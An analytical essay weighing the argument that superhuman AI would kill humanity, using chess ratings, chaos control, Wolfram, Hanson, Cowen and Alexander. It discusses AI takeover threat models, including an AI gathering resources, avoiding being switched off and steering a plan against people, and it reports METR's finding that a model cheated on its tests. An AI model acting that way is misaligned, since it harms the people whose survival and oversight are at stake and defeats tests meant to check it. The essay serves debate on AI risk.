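Yudkowsky has been confident of a bad outcome for years. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI called "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Quirk agrees with the book that AI will greatly surpass people and could defeat them, but is less persuaded that it would certainly use that power against them, or that it would not serve its makers.

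### Counting goals

The third and fourth steps resemble the lottery. Only a few possible goals include human survival, so an AI's goals probably will not. Yudkowsky and others have long defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. But the thesis implies only that a highly intelligent AI with murderous goals is possible, and a forecaster also needs to know how likely training is to produce one.

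In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger segyges makes a similar objection to a different counting argument, using phone autocorrect as an example. There are 308,915,776 strings of six letters, and at most a few tens of thousands are English words. If autocorrect chose among the strings at random, it would almost never produce a word. It usually produces the right one because its developers fitted it to what people write.

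Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they are considering the goals that would survive training, not counting all goals equally, and their point about ice cream is that many unintended goals would survive. That is a better argument, but it needs more evidence. A forecaster would have to know how easily training produces each of these goals and how close to the intended goal an AI must be for people to survive. The design of the lottery machine supplies the corresponding facts for the lottery, but nobody has measured them for AI.

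### A game whose moves nobody can predict

Another of the book's easy calls is that Stockfish, a free chess program, will beat you. A spectator who guesses each of the program's moves correctly half the time will guess all 40 moves of a game correctly only about once in a trillion games, yet she can be almost certain that Stockfish will win.

Stockfish's greater strength explains both why the spectator guesses its moves poorly and why she is confident about the result. If she could always predict its next move, she could play as well as Stockfish by making the move she predicted it would make in her position. So a player much stronger than she is must often surprise her. The result is still predictable because a strong player's moves work like damping feedback. Whatever the weaker side tries, the stronger side finds a reply that leads back towards a win, so many different games end the same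 way. To predict the result, the spectator needs to know only the players' aims and the difference in their strength.

Chess players measure this difference with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the expected score of the stronger player is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Every 400 points multiply the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten:

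| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

A score of 0.91 counts each draw as half a win, so the stronger player may win fewer than 91% of the games. She might win 82 games out of 100 and draw the other 18.

The ratings come from results. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (score − E), where K is often 20. A player rated 400 points above her opponent gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat. If her rating is too high, she keeps losing points until it matches her results. The formula therefore summarizes past games and is not a law of nature. The statistician Jeff Sonas found that in real tournaments, stronger players score somewhat less than it predicts.

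### What chess supplies and the AI case lacks

Chess has fixed rules, so nobody can win by inventing a new kind of piece. In the real world, people don't know all the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this favours the stronger mind, because a superintelligence could find possibilities that people have missed. But a forecaster who doesn't know the rules also can't tell how much skill can affect the outcome. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child. Skill can matter much more in the real world, but nobody knows how much more.

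Everyone also knows what a chess player is trying to achieve. If a spectator knew that one player was far stronger, but not whether that player was trying to win or to lose, she could predict only that the player would succeed. Similarly, a forecaster can expect a very capable AI to achieve its goal, but she needs to know something about the goal to predict what will happen to people.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a forecaster needs to know very little about an AI's goals. They give the example of the queen in chess, which is useful for nearly every plan, so a forecaster in 1975 could expect programs to protect their queens without knowing any of their plans. Matter, energy and safety from being switched off are useful for most goals in the same way. The argument is weaker because it covers most goals rather than all of them. Chess programs do sacrifice a queen when that wins the game,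 and a program built to lose would give its queen away at once. Similarly, an AI with a limited goal, or one that includes obeying people, might not gather resources without limit.

The most important difference from chess is that humanity and a superintelligence have no past games from which anyone could calculate a rating lead. Chess ratings come from millions of games, and no human has beaten one of the best programs in a serious game on equal terms for about twenty years. Ratings can predict a game between two players who have never met, but only because both have played other opponents in the same pool.

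Finally, chess players start with equal pieces. A player with only a king loses to a king and queen, however well they play, if the opponent knows the standard method. People would start with the armies, power stations and factories, while a superintelligence would start with whatever its owners had connected it to. This protection is limited, because companies are already connecting AI agents to many systems. Still, a superintelligence's lead in intelligence would have to outweigh people's lead in resources, and there is no formula for how large a lead that would take.

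The chess argument therefore refutes the objection that nobody can predict the result of a contest without predicting the moves. It doesn't show that the contest would take place or what the odds would be.

### Wolfram against Yudkowsky

In November 2024 Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram discussed AI risk on a podcast. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram acknowledged potential risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears. He returned several times to computational irreducibility. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) reports that he also said he had long been used to computers smarter than he is.

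*Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) sets out the argument more fully. Wolfram reasons that an AI that makes full use of computation will be irreducible, so nobody can foresee everything it will do. If so, nobody can know enough to forecast extinction with confidence.

But irreducibility counts equally against a confident forecast of safety. Wolfram writes that nobody can guarantee such an AI will never do anything bad. He thinks the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to give up some of the power of computation. Yudkowsky and Soares could use this to support their second and third steps.

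Irreducibility is also not enough to support Wolfram's argument because, as he agrees, even an irreducible process has some predictable features. Neither irreducibility nor the ice cube example shows whether human survival is one of them.

Wolfram also argues against the idea that one AI could improve itself until it dominates everything else. He writes that some possible program exceeds any achievement anyone names. For example, given any length of time, there is a program that runs longer and then stops. He concludes that there will eventually be an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner, perhaps in a balance like that of nature.

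This does not follow, because a program that could exist need not be running anywhere. Stockfish is probably not the best possible chess program, but that does not help a person playing against it. Even a lasting balance among AIs might not include people. Wolfram concedes part of this, noting that nature could wipe us out too and warning that centralised AI may be less stable in the short term than an ecosystem.

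*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, an account by a listener who shares Yudkowsky's fears, describes how the two men's views moved closer. Wolfram explored the idea that accidental quirks in training could give an AI a goal that nobody intended, but his intuition was that an arbitrary goal is not usually lethal. He compared goals to the shapes of mollusc shells, where every possible shape seems to find some place in nature. He therefore disagreed with Yudkowsky about the fourth step, for a reason that does not depend on irreducibility. The comparison is slight evidence, though, because an AI might compete with us for electricity or try to avoid being switched off, which molluscs do not do.

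### Steering a chaotic system

Chaos and irreducibility would limit a superintelligence too. Wolfram argues that even a vastly superhuman AI could not, in principle, systematically jump ahead of an irreducible process. Pollack, who summarises an interview with Wolfram in *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, adds that this limit may mean very little in practice for AI's effects on human life.

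If a superintelligence could not predict the weather months ahead, it presumably could not predict the course of a war or a revolution either. But it would not have to predict everything in advance to carry out a plan if it could make corrections on the way. The limits on its predictions therefore do not rule out its carrying out a plan to take over the world, although some people conclude that they do.

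Suppose someone wants to keep a quantity x close to zero, but its distance from zero doubles every minute. She can give it a push u each minute, so that

next x = 2x + u

She can measure x to within 0.01. If she only watches, an error of 0.01 grows to 1.28 after seven minutes, so she can't forecast much further than that. If she instead measures x every minute, gets the reading y, and pushes by −2y, the next value is 2x − 2y. This is twice her measurement error, so it is never more than 0.02 from zero. She can keep x near zero for years, although she could not have predicted any of her pushes ten minutes ahead. People do something similar when they balance a broom on one hand.

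Sensitivity to small changes can even help, because a small push at the right time has a large effect. In the 1980s NASA engineers used this to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft past a comet with very little fuel.

Steering also has limits. If the controller can measure only every ten minutes, an error of 0.01 grows to more than 10 before she can correct it. If her strongest push is 1 and x has already reached 1.2, then even with her best effort x rises to 1.4, then 1.8, then 2.6, and keeps growing. No amount of intelligence would help her in this second case, because her strongest push is too weak to bring x back down.

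Chaos is therefore a poor reason to feel safe from an AI that can observe the world constantly and act on it in many places. It is a better reason to doubt plans in which the AI acts once and then waits. Chaos also slows the development of new technology. If nobody can calculate how a new material or organism will behave, the AI has to experiment, and a cell culture takes time to grow however clever the experimenter is. The time and equipment required give people a chance to notice the experiments. The delay would be less of an obstacle to an AI that could wait.

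### Hanson's many small parts

Step 5 is most convincing if one AI leaps far ahead of everybody else. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this is likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds a big innovation in the design of its AI, and the team and the AI together then rapidly pull ahead.

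In a blog post called "Irreducible Detail", Hanson gives a general reason for doubt, which is that simple theories explain only part of how complicated systems work and the rest is detail. If minds are like this, intelligence consists of a great many useful parts, each of which somebody has to find and improve. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says he thinks an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings, rather than in the core functions that AI researchers might argue they can already reproduce.

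The two views of intelligence imply different rates of progress. If a mind's performance depends on one general factor, a discovery that doubles this factor doubles performance, but if performance is the sum of 1,000 equal parts, doubling one part adds 0.1%. Progress would then require thousands of discoveries, probably spread over many companies, and no small team could make them all first.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody has a simple theory of what goes on inside an AI, and the second step of their argument depends on this. But they would answer that developers don't have to find the parts one by one. A single training method, predicting text, gave language models grammar, programming and some knowledge of law all at once. A machine may be able to learn the parts quickly even if there are too many for anyone to understand.

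The success of large language models supports this reply and weakens Hanson's argument about how AI would develop, but does not entirely refute it. Even if nobody works out the detail by hand, training a model to learn it takes enormous amounts of computing and data.

If Hanson is right, his view weakens the sixth step most. People would live with many moderately capable AIs before any of them could defeat humanity, and could learn from the AIs' failures. However, slow progress by many companies changes when and how events unfold more than it changes the final result. People could also lose control gradually, without any single AI taking it from them.

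### What "intelligence" has to mean

Critics also object that "intelligence" has no definition exact enough to support a deduction about the fate of the world. There are some definitions. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to score an agent by

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The definition is exact, but no algorithm can calculate K for every environment. A high score is also little help in predicting a conflict on Earth, which is one complicated environment and therefore has a tiny weight.

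In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world. In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested a way to measure steering, based on the share of possible outcomes that the agent rates at least as highly as the one it achieves. The score, in bits, is the number of times one must halve the full set of outcomes to reach that share. An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits. This score, too, depends on how one counts the outcomes.

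An argument with several steps fails if its main word changes meaning between them, as "emulate" does in Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines cannot match people. "Superhuman" could change meaning in the same way in an argument about the outcome of superhuman AI. In the first step, it might mean an AI that beats every human at mathematics and programming. The fifth step requires an AI that can also persuade people, run laboratories and build things in secret, and evidence about the first kind of AI may not apply to this one.

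Wolfram pressed Yudkowsky on definitions for much of the debate. One reader of *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* summarises Yudkowsky's answer as a complaint that he was reporting a forest fire while Wolfram wanted to define fire first. The account itself suggests avoiding the problem by ignoring what an AI "really" wants and asking whether people would like the state of the world it brings about.

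Yudkowsky is right that a forecast does not need a definition. People knew that fire spreads through dry grass long before chemists could explain burning, but they knew it from seeing many fires. Chess ratings likewise predict results without a definition of chess skill because they are calculated from many past games. A forecaster without past cases has to rely on deduction, which depends heavily on what the words mean.

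### Testing a forecast that nobody could survive

If someone builds a superintelligence and the forecast of human extinction is right, nobody will be left to record the result, and the forecast will never be tested if nobody builds one. This does not make the forecast false or meaningless. Nobody has tested a full-scale nuclear war either, but physicists have measured the blasts of single bombs, and doctors have studied the effects of radiation.

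So the useful tests concern the separate steps. The third step predicts that training will produce behaviour that developers did not want. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tests fits this prediction, because the model had learned to get a passing score by means that nobody intended. The evidence is modest, because cheating on a test falls far short of pursuing its own goal for years, and because METR detected the cheating.

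Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that success with weaker AIs does not show that a method will work on a superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster gives their theory a 50% chance. If it is true, she expects today's AIs to behave well in a certain test with 90% probability, and if it is false, with 95%. When the AIs pass, her confidence in the theory falls to

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%

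She has learned almost nothing from the test. That is not a flaw in the theory if the two situations are so different, but she has to get her confidence from somewhere else. If she treats every failure as confirmation and every success as irrelevant, her confidence can only rise.

Defenders of the forecast could avoid this by stating in advance which results would change their minds. For example, they could say how much less they would worry if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its internal numbers, and the AI then kept those goals after gaining new abilities. The last step, from weaker AIs to a superintelligence, would still have no direct test.

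### Radical uncertainty

Perhaps nobody knows enough to make any of these estimates, as the economist Tyler Cowen believes. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, by which he means that all specific scenarios are fairly unlikely. He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine. In a conversation he describes in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that those who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case.

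The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines that astronomers see an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens might be traders, scientists, missionaries or long dead. Someone could list 100 possibilities, with killing everyone as only one of them, but that would not make its probability 1%.

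His objection is easy to check with a small example. Suppose somebody knows nothing about the effects of a superintelligence and gives every outcome on her list the same chance:

| Outcomes on the list | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| People survive; people die out | 50% |
| People stay in charge; AI rules and looks after them; AI rules and ignores them; people die out | 25% |
| People survive; they die out through disease; through war; through the loss of farmland | 75% |

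All three lists cover the same possibilities, but the second divides survival into three parts and the third divides extinction into three. Her knowledge is the same in each row, yet the rule of equal chances gives three different answers.

The probabilities of the different kinds of survival must add up to the total probability of survival, so listing more kinds doesn't make survival more likely. If the chance of survival is 50%, dividing it among three kinds leaves the chance of extinction at 50%. A forecaster therefore has to base her probabilities on something other than the number of outcomes she lists.

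Extinction can be likely even if every specific scenario that leads to it is unlikely, because it covers many scenarios. Cowen is right that any one of them, such as the release of a particular disease in a particular month, is improbable. In the same way, each path the molecules in the glass could take has a negligible chance, but the chance that the ice cube will melt is close to 100%.

The same point is a problem for Alexander, who writes that you should give a statement a probability of 50% if you are totally uncertain about it. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of invented words. Suppose a bloxor can be greeblic, florbic or trundic, but only one of them. Giving each possibility 50% would bring the total to 150%. The rule works for a single question in isolation, but the probability it gives depends on how the question is worded.

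Past cases do not settle the weights either. According to Astral Codex Ten, someone could count about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which killed humanity, and put the risk from superhuman AI near 0%. Someone else could count about a dozen times when a more intelligent species followed an earlier one, claim that it wiped out the earlier species each time, and put the risk near 100%. The second count oversimplifies human evolution, since Neanderthals and modern humans interbred. But nobody has a neutral way to decide whether a superintelligence is more like an invention or a species.

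Cowen's essay also includes a psychological argument that because destroying is easier than creating, disasters are easier to describe than successes, and people who discuss the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. That may well happen, but if destruction really is easier, disasters should also be more likely than they would be otherwise. The observation is therefore a reason both to distrust vivid stories and to take the danger seriously.

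Alexander estimated a 33% chance of extinction by weighing arguments. Complete ignorance would not justify that number, Cowen's "distant possibility", or the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, because each requires a reason to give some outcomes more weight than others. The reason Yudkowsky and Soares give is that most goals that training could produce would lead a sufficiently capable AI to actions that people would not survive. Their forecast is an easy call only if that claim is nearly certain.

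Some people take a position on whether to build superhuman AI without settling the forecast. Quirk thinks nobody should build a superintelligence, whether the chance of disaster is 10%, 50% or 90%. Cowen would go ahead, arguing that stopping AI would not preserve the stability of recent decades, which is ending anyway, and that AI might help people deal with other threats to their survival.
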